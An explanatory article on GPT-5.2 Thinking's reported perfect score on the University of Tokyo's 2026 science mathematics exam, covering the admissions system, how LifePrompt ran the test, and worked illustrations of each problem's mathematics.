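# GPT-5.2 Thinking's perfect score on the University of Tokyo's 2026 science mathematics exam

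## What is the University of Tokyo science mathematics exam?

In April 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a language model from OpenAI, had scored 120 out of 120 on the mathematics exam that science applicants to the University of Tokyo sat that February. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 38 on the 2025 exam in LifePrompt's test a year earlier.

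The University of Tokyo was founded in 1877 and is usually ranked as the most prestigious university in Japan. It writes its own entrance exam, holds it once a year in late February, and uses the results to fill nearly 3,000 places. Applicants may apply to only one national university in this main round, so those who do badly may have to wait a year to try again. The mathematics paper takes up the first of the exam's two afternoons.

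### Two stages and 550 points

Applicants first take the Common Test, a multiple-choice exam that universities across Japan use. In 2026 it was held on 17 and 18 January (Obunsha, *2026年 共通テスト平均点［中間集計］*, 2026). The university's own written exam, the *niji shiken* (second-stage exam), followed on 25 and 26 February.

The rules for combining the two scores stand in the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 東京大学入学者募集要項（前期日程）* (2024), its application guidelines for the 2025 intake. The Common Test has a maximum of 1,000 points, which the university multiplies by 0.11. The second-stage exam has a maximum of 440 points, which count in full:

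total (out of 550) = 0.11 × Common Test score + second-stage score

An applicant with 900 on the Common Test and 250 on the second-stage exam therefore gets 99 + 250 = 349 points. The total was still 550 points in 2026, and Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reported the results of ChatGPT and the best human applicants on that scale.

For science applicants the points divide by subject as follows.

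| Subject | Second-stage points | Second-stage minutes | Common Test points | Common Test points after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 80 | 100 | 200 | 22 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 150 | 200 | 22 |
| Science (two subjects) | 120 | 150 | 200 | 22 |
| Foreign language | 120 | 120 | 200 | 22 |
| Geography, history or civics | none | none | 100 | 11 |
| Informatics | none | none | 100 | 11 |
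| Total | 440 | 520 | 1,000 | 110 |

Mathematics is worth 142 of the 550 points across both stages, a little over a quarter, and 120 of the 142 come from a single written paper.

The university also uses Common Test scores to decide who may sit the second-stage exam when applications exceed a set multiple of the places on offer. The applicants who pass this screening are strong. In 2025, those in the science tracks averaged between 879 and 901 out of 1,000, depending on the track, according to the University of Tokyo's table of that year's scores, *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025). By comparison, the interim national averages that Obunsha collected in January 2026 for Japanese, mathematics and English came to about 58% of the available points.

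Once applicants pass the Common Test screening, their Common Test scores matter much less. In the most competitive science track, the scores of those who passed the screening in 2025 ranged from 770 to 989, a gap of 219 points that shrinks to about 24 after scaling. The written papers decide most of the final result. The lowest successful total is usually around 60% of the maximum, according to Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), a press release from the company that runs the Toshin preparatory schools. An applicant can therefore leave a good part of the mathematics paper unfinished and still get in.

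### The three science tracks

Applicants choose one of six tracks, three in the humanities and three in the sciences, rather than a department. Those admitted spend two years in a common college before moving to a specialist faculty. Applicants to all three science tracks take the same mathematics exam.

Natural Sciences I is the largest, with 1,108 places in the 2025 guidelines. Its students concentrate on mathematics, physics and chemistry, and most go on to engineering or the physical sciences. The Faculty of Engineering reserves 805 of its 984 places for them. Natural Sciences II has 532 places. Its students tend to focus on biology and chemistry, and many go on to agriculture, pharmacy or the sciences. Natural Sciences III has 97 places and leads mainly to medicine. It is the most competitive of the three, and press reports about AI and this exam nearly always use its top scorer as the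 human benchmark.

The 2025 totals of successful applicants give an idea of the difference.

| Track | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Sciences I | 321.00 | 348.86 | 444.05 |
| Natural Sciences II | 313.15 | 333.25 | 423.86 |
| Natural Sciences III | 368.67 | 395.27 | 473.06 |

In Natural Sciences I, the highest and lowest scores among admitted applicants were about 123 points apart, nearly the same as the 120 points the mathematics paper is worth. The 2026 AI score was 82 points higher than the 2025 one, a difference equal to about two thirds of that gap.

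Applicants to Natural Sciences III must also submit a handwritten statement of up to 400 characters on why they want to study medicine, and attend an interview the day after the written exam. Interviewers look at motivation, logic, ethics and communication. The 550 points make up the entire academic score in this track, but the university's guidelines warn that it may reject an applicant whatever that score is.

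### The mathematics paper

The science mathematics paper of 2026 had six problems, 150 minutes and 120 points, as Academic Jobs, a higher-education site, describes it. That is 25 minutes a problem on average, including the time to write the solution out. Applicants work by hand, without a calculator. (Humanities applicants sit a different and shorter mathematics paper, 100 minutes for 80 points, which leaves out the more advanced calculus.)

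The syllabus is that of Japanese high schools, which split mathematics into six courses. The guidelines for 2025 put four of them in scope from beginning to end:

- Mathematics I, which includes quadratic functions, trigonometric ratios and basic statistics
- Mathematics II, which includes coordinate geometry, exponential, logarithmic and trigonometric functions, and a first look at calculus
- Mathematics III, which covers limits and the differential and integral calculus of general functions
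- Mathematics A, which includes counting, probability, plane geometry and some work with whole numbers

The university takes sequences and statistical inference from Mathematics B, and vectors, plane curves and the complex plane (which represents complex numbers as points, so that multiplication becomes rotation and stretching) from Mathematics C. The exam includes no university-level material such as abstract algebra or the theory of differential equations. A reader who has taken a good school calculus course could understand every question, but probably couldn't answer many of them in the time allowed. Preparatory schools found the 2026 paper unusually hard even by this exam's standards.

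In its guidelines, the University of Tokyo promises never to require knowledge or techniques beyond the national curriculum. The difficulty comes from having to strip a problem of its surface detail, express what remains mathematically, and then combine tools from different parts of the syllabus, so an applicant may know every formula a solution needs and still not know how to begin.

The university also expects students to explain, logically and in correct mathematical language, how they reached an answer, not just calculate it. Another person should be able to follow the reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of a function on an interval. A student might find a point where the derivative is zero, compute the function there, and write down the correct number. The argument would still be incomplete, because a zero derivative can also mark a minimum or a flat spot, and the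 largest value may be at an end of the interval. A full solution shows where the function rises and falls and compares the candidates before stating the maximum.

A human grader reads the whole answer on the Tokyo exam, which is important for interpreting the AI result. Many mathematics benchmarks for language models compare only a final number with an answer key, so a model can score on them with a lucky guess or a faulty derivation. On the Tokyo exam, a solver who gets lost halfway may also earn partial credit for correct steps.

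The university does not publish how many points each step earns. Its guidelines give a maximum for each subject but no breakdown within it. An even split would make each of the six problems worth 20 points, but that figure is not official. Preparatory schools that mark practice answers therefore have to devise their own scales, as does anyone who marks an AI model's answers. The university publishes the aims of its questions, and answers, on its website. Its rules for reusing exam questions, *東京大学第２次学力試験入学試験問題等の２次利用について* (2016), require anyone who publishes other solutions or point allocations to state that they are not the university's.

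The university publishes the highest, lowest and average total scores of successful applicants in each track, but no averages for mathematics alone. Each applicant can look up their own marks by subject in April. There is no official count of how many people, if any, scored 120 on the 2026 paper.

### LifePrompt and Kawaijuku

LifePrompt is a small AI company that helps other companies adopt AI. Satoshi Endo founded it in 2023, two years after he graduated from the University of Tokyo's Faculty of Engineering. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, a set of slides for a Tokyo education council, Endo (2025) says the company builds AI agents that do office work through tools such as Slack and email, and organises clients' internal documents so that AI systems can use them safely.

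The company has run AI models through Japanese entrance exams since July 2023, starting with the Common Test and adding the University of Tokyo's own exam in March 2024. Endo explains in the slides that it chose these exams because most Japanese people know them, so a score is meaningful even to people who have never heard of an AI benchmark. He also draws a lesson for business, announcing next to the list of tests an era in which anyone can cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo calibre.

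LifePrompt has a commercial interest in a striking score and the press coverage it brings. The slides list the *Nikkei* newspaper, Kyodo News and two television networks among Endo's media appearances. When he commented on the 2026 result to Kyodo News, he went straight to the need for companies to adopt AI with the next 10 to 20 years in mind, which is what his company sells. This doesn't make the score wrong, but it is a reason to care who marked the exam.

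Instructors from Kawaijuku, not LifePrompt, graded the written answers. Kawaijuku is one of Japan's largest preparatory schools, private institutions where students train for university entrance exams, often for a full extra year after high school. Five days before the second-stage exam, Kawaijuku (2026) also published a nationwide analysis of that year's applications, which counted 235,310 applications to the main round at national and public universities and traced how a harder Common Test had pushed students towards safer choices. Its instructors know the Tokyo exam well, but they are not the university's examiners and had no access to its marking scheme.

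### GPT-5.2 Thinking

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 Thinking on 11 December 2025, eleven weeks before the exam. *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents it and a costlier version, GPT-5.2 Pro, as OpenAI's strongest work yet in science and mathematics. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was allowed to run Python code, solved 40.3% of the questions in the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems well beyond any school syllabus.

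GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model. Every language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on everything written so far. An ordinary model begins its answer at once, so it has little room to work anything out first. A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, if asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, an ordinary model has to give the number almost immediately. A reasoning model can add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, subtract the 6 multiples of 15 that were counted twice, and get 47. It can then test the method on the numbers from 1 to 15, where the formula gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, by listing the multiples. Each step can build on the earlier ones, and the model can correct a mistake before it answers.

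Developers teach models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. Over time the model gets better at splitting a problem into parts, dropping approaches that aren't working, and checking results. More working takes more computing time, so OpenAI provides a "reasoning effort" setting, which it turned to the maximum for the FrontierMath test. OpenAI's o1, which LifePrompt tested in 2025, was an early reasoning model.

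## How was GPT-5.2 Thinking tested, and what did it score?

LifePrompt gave the 2026 exam to GPT-5.2 Thinking and to two rival models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from Google and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. Most of what is known about the last two in this test comes from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, a South Korean summary of a *Nikkei* article of 27 April 2026. The summary presents the three as their makers' most advanced models. That wasn't quite right for OpenAI, which already offered the costlier GPT-5.2 Pro. Press reports mostly call the winner ChatGPT, the name of OpenAI's chat application, but the model behind it was GPT-5.2 Thinking.

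### From exam paper to total score

The first results came from the Common Test in January. LifePrompt tested the then-latest version of ChatGPT on 15 subjects. The model scored 97% overall, with full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economy, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese. No applicant takes all 15 subjects, but together they include enough to calculate both a science and a humanities total.

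LifePrompt then moved on to the second-stage exams of Japan's two most prestigious national universities, the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. According to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026), these were the written papers that applicants had sat in February for the main admission round.

Kyodo News reports that the company converted the questions into images before giving them to ChatGPT. Images keep the layout and any diagrams that an applicant would see, but the model has to read them correctly before it can solve the problems. Such models usually divide an image into small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which they process along with any text. A small misreading can ruin a solution. For example, a model that misread x² as x³ when integrating from 0 to 1 would get 1/4 instead of 1/3. A perfect score therefore means that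 GPT-5.2 also read six problems in Japanese from images without a damaging mistake.

The models wrote out their answers, and Kawaijuku's instructors marked them. LifePrompt then added the Common Test points to get a total out of 550.

### The University of Tokyo results

The table lists the University of Tokyo exam scores that Kyodo News, Asia News Network and The Asia Business Daily reported. It shows only a percentage for subjects where the coverage gave no points.

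| Result | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science total (of 550) | 503 | 496 | passed, no figure |
| Humanities total (of 550) | 452 | no figure | passed, no figure |
| Science mathematics (of 120) | 120 | no figure | no figure |
| Humanities mathematics (of 80) | 80 | no figure | no figure |
| Physics | over 90% | no figure | 100% |
| Chemistry | over 90% | no figure | no figure |
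| English | 90% | no figure | no figure |
| Japanese | weak, no figure | no figure | no figure |
| World history | 25% | 80% | no figure |
| Japanese history | weak, no figure | 70% | above 70% |

The Asia Business Daily reports that Claude got a perfect score in the university's "Department of Physics". This almost certainly means the physics exam, since applicants choose a track rather than a department.

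On Kyoto University's entrance exams, GPT-5.2 scored 771 for the Faculty of Law and 1,176 for the Faculty of Medicine, higher than the top successful applicant to each. It got full marks in chemistry and both mathematics papers at Kyoto, and in both mathematics papers at Tokyo.

### Where GPT-5.2 lost points

Outside the science mathematics paper, GPT-5.2 took 383 of the remaining 430 points, or 89%. (Those 430 include 22 for mathematics in the Common Test.) The decimals in its total make it possible to go further. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, the text of a current affairs broadcast, gives the science total as 503.59. If Kawaijuku's instructors awarded whole marks, the .59 must come from the Common Test, whose score the university multiplies by 0.11. Only a score ending in 69 produces that fraction, and the one that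 fits January's 97% is 969 out of 1,000:

Common Test: 0.11 × 969 = 106.59

Second-stage exam: 503.59 − 106.59 = 397

GPT-5.2 probably earned 397 of the 440 points on the written papers. It earned all 120 points in mathematics, which leaves 277 of 320 for English, Japanese and the two sciences.

English at 90% accounts for about 108 of the 277 points. Physics and chemistry are worth 120 together, and at over 90% they account for at least another 108. That leaves between 49 and 61 of the 80 points for Japanese. This estimate relies on rounded percentages, but it fits the reports that GPT-5.2 struggled in Japanese. If it is right, Japanese accounted for around half of the 46 points the model lost, and perhaps more.

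By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2's total would have been 421.59 if it had scored 38 in mathematics, as OpenAI's model did in 2025, and kept its other scores. To beat the best human total of 453.60, it needed a little over 70 of the 120 mathematics points, well below the perfect score it achieved.

In the humanities, GPT-5.2 lost 98 points, about twice as many as in science, despite full marks in mathematics. History accounted for much of the loss. Kyodo News reports 25% on essay-style questions in subjects like world history, while The Asia Business Daily reports 25% for world history as a whole. The Asia Business Daily says the markers found "knowledge but weak logical connections". GPT-5.2 also lost points for answers that went over the length limit.

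Some language models could write history essays. Gemini got 80% in the same subject, and its total in the humanities subjects was higher than GPT-5.2's. Claude had the best mark of the three in Japanese history. Science applicants don't write history essays in the second stage, so the history marks don't affect the science total of 503.

### Did Gemini also get a perfect score?

The Asia Business Daily reports that Gemini got perfect scores in three mathematics subjects, but doesn't name them. They can't all be University of Tokyo papers, because Tokyo has only two mathematics papers in its second stage. Kyoto University has two more. If the three are among these four, Gemini lost points on exactly one, which could have been Tokyo's science paper.

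GPT-5.2 is the only model with a confirmed 120 on this paper in LifePrompt's test. Gemini may also have scored 120, but its total of 496 isn't enough to tell, because a slightly lower mathematics score could have been offset by a slightly higher one in, say, Japanese.

Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) claims that all three models beat every applicant. The reported scores support this for GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the Tokyo science exam, where both finished more than 40 points above the top applicant, but they don't support it for Claude. The Asia Business Daily names only the OpenAI and Google models as having beaten the top human score, and reports that Claude exceeded the passing thresholds. Further down, Gizchina's article also says only that Claude exceeded those thresholds.

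Claude cleared the 2026 threshold for Natural Sciences III, which would have been remarkable a year or two earlier, but its score could lie almost anywhere above that threshold. In 2025, the highest successful total in that track was 104 points above the lowest (University of Tokyo, 2025), so passing is very different from coming first.

### The 30-minute figure

No good source supports the claim that GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes to complete the mathematics exam. None of the news reports cited here gives a time for it.

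Even if the 30-minute figure is right, it's unclear what it measures. Thirty minutes for all six problems would be five minutes each, a fifth of what an applicant has. But the figure might cover only the time the model took to generate its answers, not the time needed to prepare the images, or it might be the total for separate runs done in parallel. A student's 150 minutes include reading the questions, thinking, writing and checking. Without the original measurement, the two times can't be reliably compared.

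### Unreported settings

How a language model is run can change its score a good deal. The news coverage leaves out most details of how GPT-5.2 Thinking was run, although LifePrompt may have recorded them elsewhere.

The number of attempts matters most. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a flawed one on the next. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each of six problems perfectly. Its chance of a perfect paper is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the testers ran the whole paper three times and kept the best result, that chance would rise to about 90%. There is no sign that LifePrompt did this, but a score of 120 means more if it came from the first and only attempt.

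LifePrompt's choice of reasoning effort is also unknown. Such choices can matter on very hard problems. The Decoder reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI ran tests on FrontierMath's most difficult tier, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at the "xhigh" effort level and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. Those scores compare two versions of the model rather than two settings of the same one, and a school-level exam leaves less room for differences. Still, a score of 110 in a repeat of LifePrompt's test at a lower setting wouldn't necessarily contradict the original result.

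According to the Asia Business Daily broadcast, LifePrompt blocked internet searches and ChatGPT relied only on its internal data. Searches could have turned up the worked solutions that preparatory schools post soon after the exam. The broadcast doesn't mention whether the model could run code. With Python, a model can check an integral numerically or try thousands of whole numbers in a moment, which can reveal a wrong answer before it writes the proof. Running code could therefore make a perfect score considerably easier, though the model would still have to write the proofs itself.

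The coverage doesn't include the prompt that accompanied the images either. A bare request to solve the problem might produce a short answer with gaps in the argument, while a request for a complete proof, suitable for a University of Tokyo examiner, would probably produce a fuller one. Since the markers gave points for reasoning, the wording could affect the score independently of the model's mathematical ability. In other subjects, where GPT-5.2 broke length limits, it could matter just as much whether the prompt stressed those limits.

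LifePrompt must have run the second-stage test between the exam in late February and the announcement on 27 April. According to Endo's slides, the company ran its two earlier University of Tokyo tests in March 2024 and March 2025, so March is a reasonable guess for 2026. A more exact date would help determine which solutions were already online and whether OpenAI had updated the model since its release.

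None of these reports reproduces GPT-5.2's solutions, so a mathematics teacher reading them can't re-mark the six answers to look for a skipped case or an unjustified step. Readers have to rely on the judgement of Kawaijuku's instructors for the score of 120.

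## What did the six problems ask, and why was the paper hard?

A score of 120 means that GPT-5.2 got full marks on all six problems, including one that a Kawaijuku instructor considered very hard to finish in the time allowed. The questions are easy to look up, unlike GPT-5.2's answers. Three weeks before the exam, Kawaijuku (2026) announced that it would post sample answers and comments online, with links to the question papers on the Sankei News site.

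Fumihiko Kimura, a mathematics instructor at Kawaijuku, judges the science paper harder than the 2025 one in *数学 2026 分析と対策* (2026), his review of the year's entrance exams. Part (1) of every problem was approachable, he says, but many problems became difficult from part (2) onwards. He senses that the university tried harder than before to keep applicants from handing in blank pages. He recommends aiming for a high score on problems 2 and 4.

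Kimura probably formed this view before he could have known how the AI models did. He says he had almost no information yet about the later round of national university exams in March, and LifePrompt's result came out on 27 April.

Kimura covers the whole country in a few pages, so he doesn't discuss problems 1, 3 and 5 individually. Academic Jobs' *Tokyo University 2026前期 Secondary Science Math Deemed Historically Hardest Level* (2026) gives a short label for each of the six problems and second-hand ratings from preparatory schools. Some of the labels read like garbled translations. The labels indicate the area of mathematics reasonably well, but not the exact question.

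### Problems 1 to 5

Problem 1 was about calculus with trigonometric functions. Academic Jobs mentions sin(cos x − x), Taylor expansions, integrals and tedious differentiation. Its later article, *UTokyo 2026 Entrance Exam Difficulty* (2026), also mentions inequalities. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point with a polynomial, such as 1 − x²/2 for cos x near x = 0.

Since the university promises to stay within the school curriculum, applicants shouldn't have needed the general theory of Taylor expansions. They can prove particular cases with ordinary calculus. To show that cos x is at least 1 − x²/2 when x ≥ 0, take the difference between the two:

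h(x) = cos x − 1 + x²/2

Its derivative, x − sin x, is 0 at x = 0 and never decreases, because the second derivative, 1 − cos x, is never negative. So h starts at 0 and never falls below it, which proves the inequality. A solver can get started by studying the difference between the two functions instead of comparing them directly.

The expression sin(cos x − x) also shows why someone might complain about the differentiation. Its first derivative is

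−(1 + sin x) cos(cos x − x)

and its second derivative is

−(1 + sin x)² sin(cos x − x) − cos x cos(cos x − x)

A sign error in the first line makes the second line wrong. A solver can reduce this risk by substituting u = cos x − x. As x increases, u decreases, so each value of u corresponds to exactly one x, and the solver can work with sin u. Academic Jobs lists a substitution among the techniques for problem 1, without specifying which one.

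Problem 2 was about probability and, going by Academic Jobs' label, concerned the chance that three points form a triangle. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which suggests counting the sets of three that do and subtracting them from the total. In a square grid of nine points, a simpler case than an exam would use, there are 84 ways to choose three points. Eight of these give a straight line (three rows, three columns and two diagonals), so the probability of a triangle is 76/84, or 19/21. A larger grid has lines at many more angles, and some contain more than three points, so it is easy to miss a line or count one twice unless the solver works systematically.

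Everyone who rated the problems found problem 2 the easiest. Humanities applicants got the same problem, and Kimura thinks a fair number of them solved it completely. The science and humanities papers had not shared any problems in 2024 or 2025. GPT-5.2 got full marks on both papers in 2026, so if LifePrompt ran them separately, the model solved problem 2 twice.

Problem 3 was to find a locus, the set of positions a moving point can take. According to Academic Jobs, it involved both a plane and three-dimensional space. The standard approach is to write the point's coordinates in terms of a parameter, such as an angle, and eliminate the parameter.

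Suppose a rod of length 2 slides with one end on the positive x-axis and the other on the positive y-axis. If it makes an angle θ with the x-axis, its ends are at (2 cos θ, 0) and (0, 2 sin θ), and its midpoint is at (cos θ, sin θ). Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the midpoint lies on the circle x² + y² = 1. It traces only a quarter of that circle, because θ runs from 0° to 90°, but a hurried applicant might give the whole circle as the answer. Academic Jobs lists "conditions" among the difficulties in problem 3, which may well mean restrictions like this one. They are harder to keep track of in space, where there is a third coordinate and often a second parameter.

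Kimura writes that Problem 4 was about tangents to the graph of a cubic function, one whose highest power is x³. Academic Jobs calls them "triple tangents", perhaps because the Japanese term for a cubic function literally means a function of the third degree. Academic Jobs also mentions areas, angles and similar figures.

The usual way into a question about tangents is to give a name to the point where the line touches the curve. On the curve y = x³, the tangent at x = t has slope 3t² and equation

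y = 3t²x − 2t³

To count the tangents through the point (1, 1/2), the solver substitutes the point and gets 4t³ − 6t² + 1 = 0, which factorises as (2t − 1)(2t² − 2t − 1) = 0. This has three different real solutions, so there are three tangents. For a general point the equation won't factorise so neatly, and the solver has to sketch the cubic in t to see whether it has one, two or three real solutions.

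Parts (1) and (2) of problem 4 also appeared in the humanities paper as parts (2) and (3), after an extra warm-up question. So neither part needed the advanced calculus that only science applicants have to know, which fits Kimura's advice to look for points here.

Problem 5 was about complex numbers and, according to Academic Jobs, involved the largest and smallest argument and "star-shaped regions". The argument of a complex number is its direction from 0, measured as an angle from the positive real axis. For example, in the disc of radius 1 around the number 2, the largest argument is 30°, at the point where a line from 0 just touches the upper edge. A solver who chose the disc's highest point, 2 + i, would get about 26.6° instead.

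In geometry, a region is star-shaped if it contains a point from which the straight segment to any other point in the region stays inside it. Academic Jobs doesn't explain whether it means this or a figure that looks like a star.

Many Japanese applicants do badly on complex numbers. On the Common Test in January, those who chose the optional question on complex numbers and curves averaged 2.7 points out of 16, although Kimura assumes that most were science students who had studied the topic. He liked the question but suspects that many ran out of time, since it came last in a 70-minute exam.

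### Problem 6: divisors and remainders

Kimura describes problem 6 more precisely, as a question about how two functions of a positive integer n behave. The first, f(n), is the number of divisors of n that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and the second, g(n), is the number that leave remainder 2.

The number 28 makes a convenient example.

| Divisor of 28 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
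| Remainder on division by 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Four divisors leave remainder 1 and two leave remainder 2, so f(28) = 4 and g(28) = 2.

Academic Jobs describes listing the divisors as the easy part of problem 6 and the deeper insight as the hard part. Listing the divisors answers the question only for a single n, so a solver needs to know how the remainders depend on the prime factors to prove a result for every n.

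If two numbers leave remainders r and s on division by 3, their product leaves the same remainder as r × s. Two numbers with remainder 2 therefore have a product with remainder 1, since 2 × 2 = 4, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1. So we can give each divisor with remainder 1 the value +1 and each divisor with remainder 2 the value −1. Divisors that are multiples of 3 get the value 0, because they count towards neither f nor g. The sum of these values over all the divisors is f(n) − g(n).

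This sum splits into a product with one bracket for each prime. Every divisor of 28 = 2² × 7 comes from choosing one of 1, 2 and 4, choosing one of 1 and 7, and multiplying the two. The values of 1, 2 and 4 are +1, −1 and +1. The values of 1 and 7 are both +1. So

f(28) − g(28) = (1 − 1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 2

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, one for each divisor in the table.

The same works for any n. Every prime other than 3 has the form 3k + 1, such as 7 or 13, or 3k + 2, such as 2, 5 or 11. The exponent of a prime is the number of times it appears in the factorisation.

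- A prime of the form 3k + 1 with exponent a contributes 1 + 1 + … + 1, with a + 1 terms, so its bracket is a + 1.
- A prime of the form 3k + 2 with exponent b contributes 1 − 1 + 1 − …, with b + 1 terms. The bracket is 1 if b is even and 0 if b is odd.
- The prime 3 contributes 1 + 0 + 0 + …, so its bracket is always 1.

If any bracket is 0, the whole product is 0. So if some prime of the form 3k + 2 has an odd exponent in n, then f(n) − g(n) = 0. Otherwise, f(n) − g(n) is the product of (exponent + 1) over all primes of the form 3k + 1 that divide n, or 1 if there are no such primes.

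It follows that f(n) is never smaller than g(n). Pairing the divisors also shows directly why an odd exponent makes them equal. In 14 = 2 × 7, the prime 2 has exponent 1, so each odd divisor can be paired with its double, 1 with 2 and 7 with 14. Doubling switches the remainder between 1 and 2, so each pair adds one to f and one to g.

Academic Jobs mentions 2,800 in connection with problem 6. Its factorisation is 2⁴ × 5² × 7. Both 2 and 5 are of the form 3k + 2, but their exponents are even, so only the 7 affects the difference, and f(2800) − g(2800) = 1 + 1 = 2. There are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 divisors and none is a multiple of 3, so f(2800) + g(2800) = 30. Therefore f(2800) = 16 and g(2800) = 14. An applicant could also get this answer by listing all 30 divisors.

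Kimura says part (2) is a seriously difficult problem that applicants would struggle to solve in the time, but neither he nor Academic Jobs quotes it. Another question about the same two functions can illustrate how much harder they are to work with when n is unknown: if g(n) equals some positive integer m, what values can f(n) take?

Let P be the product of (exponent + 1) over the primes of the form 3k + 1, and let Q be the same product over the primes of the form 3k + 2. The number of divisors that aren't multiples of 3 is PQ, so f(n) + g(n) = PQ. There are two cases.

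If some prime of the form 3k + 2 has an odd exponent in the factorization of n, f(n) and g(n) are equal, so f(n) = m. This can happen for every m, because 2^(2m − 1) has 2m divisors, half with remainder 1 and half with remainder 2 when divided by 3.

If all those exponents are even, Q is odd and f(n) − g(n) = P. Subtracting this from f(n) + g(n) = PQ and halving gives

g(n) = P × (Q − 1)/2

Since (Q − 1)/2 is a whole number, P divides m. So f(n) = m + d, where d is a divisor of m.

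The remaining step is to show that every divisor d of m occurs. If n = 7^(d − 1) × 2^(2m/d), then P = d and Q = 2m/d + 1, so the formula gives g(n) = m. The possible values of f(n) are therefore m, and m + d for each divisor d of m.

For m = 2, the possible values are 2, 3 and 4, produced by the numbers 8, 16 and 28 respectively. A student might guess the answer by trying small values of n, but would still need to prove that no other value is possible and that each of these occurs. Students can easily lose marks on a written proof by leaving out the second part.

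A similar idea appeared in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME I Problem 8* gives the problem, which is to count the divisors of 17,017¹⁷ that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12, and then give the last three digits of the count.

The prime factors of 17,017 are 7, 11, 13 and 17, which leave remainders 7, 11, 1 and 5 when divided by 12. The squares of 7, 11 and 5 all leave remainder 1, so for the primes 7, 11 and 17 it only matters whether the exponent is odd or even. The exponent of 13 doesn't matter. Each exponent can be any whole number from 0 to 17, which allows nine even values and nine odd ones.

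A divisor leaves remainder 5 if the exponent of 17 is odd and those of 7 and 11 are even. It also leaves remainder 5 if the exponents of 7 and 11 are odd and that of 17 is even, because 7 × 11 = 77 does. Each case covers 9 × 9 × 9 × 18 = 13,122 divisors, for a total of 26,244, so the answer is 244.

AIME contestants submit only a numerical answer. But according to Academic Jobs, Problem 6 asked for proofs, so Tokyo applicants had to justify the claims about remainders as well as use them.

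In 2025 and 2026, universities kept setting integer problems as hard as the old ones, even though the current curriculum had dropped the unit on properties of integers from Mathematics A. Kimura recalls that some had predicted fewer such problems after the change, but integers remained in another unit, on mathematics and human activity. Kimura thinks applicants should keep preparing for these problems.

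### How hard was it?

Academic Jobs collected ratings from several preparatory schools and tutoring companies. At one of them, Carpe Diem, current University of Tokyo students rated the six problems relative to each other, from A (easiest) to D (hardest). Its article also gives a second set of ratings, whose origin is unclear, and how long each problem except problem 2 should take.

| Problem | Subject | Carpe Diem rating | Second rating | Minutes |
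|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trigonometric functions and calculus | B | C | 40 |
| 2 | Probability | A | none | none |
| 3 | Locus | D | B to C | 30 |
| 4 | Tangents to a cubic | D | B to C | 35 |
| 5 | Complex numbers | C | C | 35 |
| 6 | Divisors and remainders | D | D | 60 |

Problem 6 is in the hardest category in both sets of ratings. The Carpe Diem students also put problems 3 and 4 there, but those two are the easiest of the five problems in the second set. Kimura's advice on problem 4 is closer to the second rating. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because he was pointing out where applicants could pick up marks, while the Carpe Diem students were comparing whole problems. Still, Kimura is the better guide because he signs his own analysis, whereas Academic Jobs summarises other people's.

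The time estimates may be a better guide to the difficulty than the letters. Academic Jobs reports that a company called Flystone put the standard time for the whole paper at 225 minutes, while the exam allowed 150. The five times in the table add up to 200 minutes, which would leave 25 for problem 2. By these estimates, an applicant who skipped problem 6 would still need 165 minutes for the rest. Nearly everyone would have to leave something unfinished, including people who could solve every problem without a time limit.

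Choosing which problems to attempt was therefore part of the test. Kimura makes the same point about entrance exams across Japan, some of which deliberately include a problem that nobody could be expected to finish. He advises applicants to recognise the standard problems and solve those without mistakes, which can be enough for admission but not for a perfect score.

The difficulty was also partly conceptual. Sundai, another large preparatory school, noted the heavy computation and demanding written explanations. Z-kai, known for its correspondence courses, emphasised the need for logic over routine methods. People on social media called problem 6 *ningai*, or inhuman.

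There is good evidence that the paper was harder than the 2025 one, but not that it was the hardest since the 2000s. Academic Jobs says the preparatory schools agree that it was, but Kimura compares it only with 2025. The site's two articles are also inconsistent about earlier papers, with one describing the years since 2018 as relatively easy and the other reporting complaints about how heavy the papers have been since then. The later article gives the science exam 120 minutes and 100 points, while the university's guidelines for 2025 set 150 minutes and 120 points.

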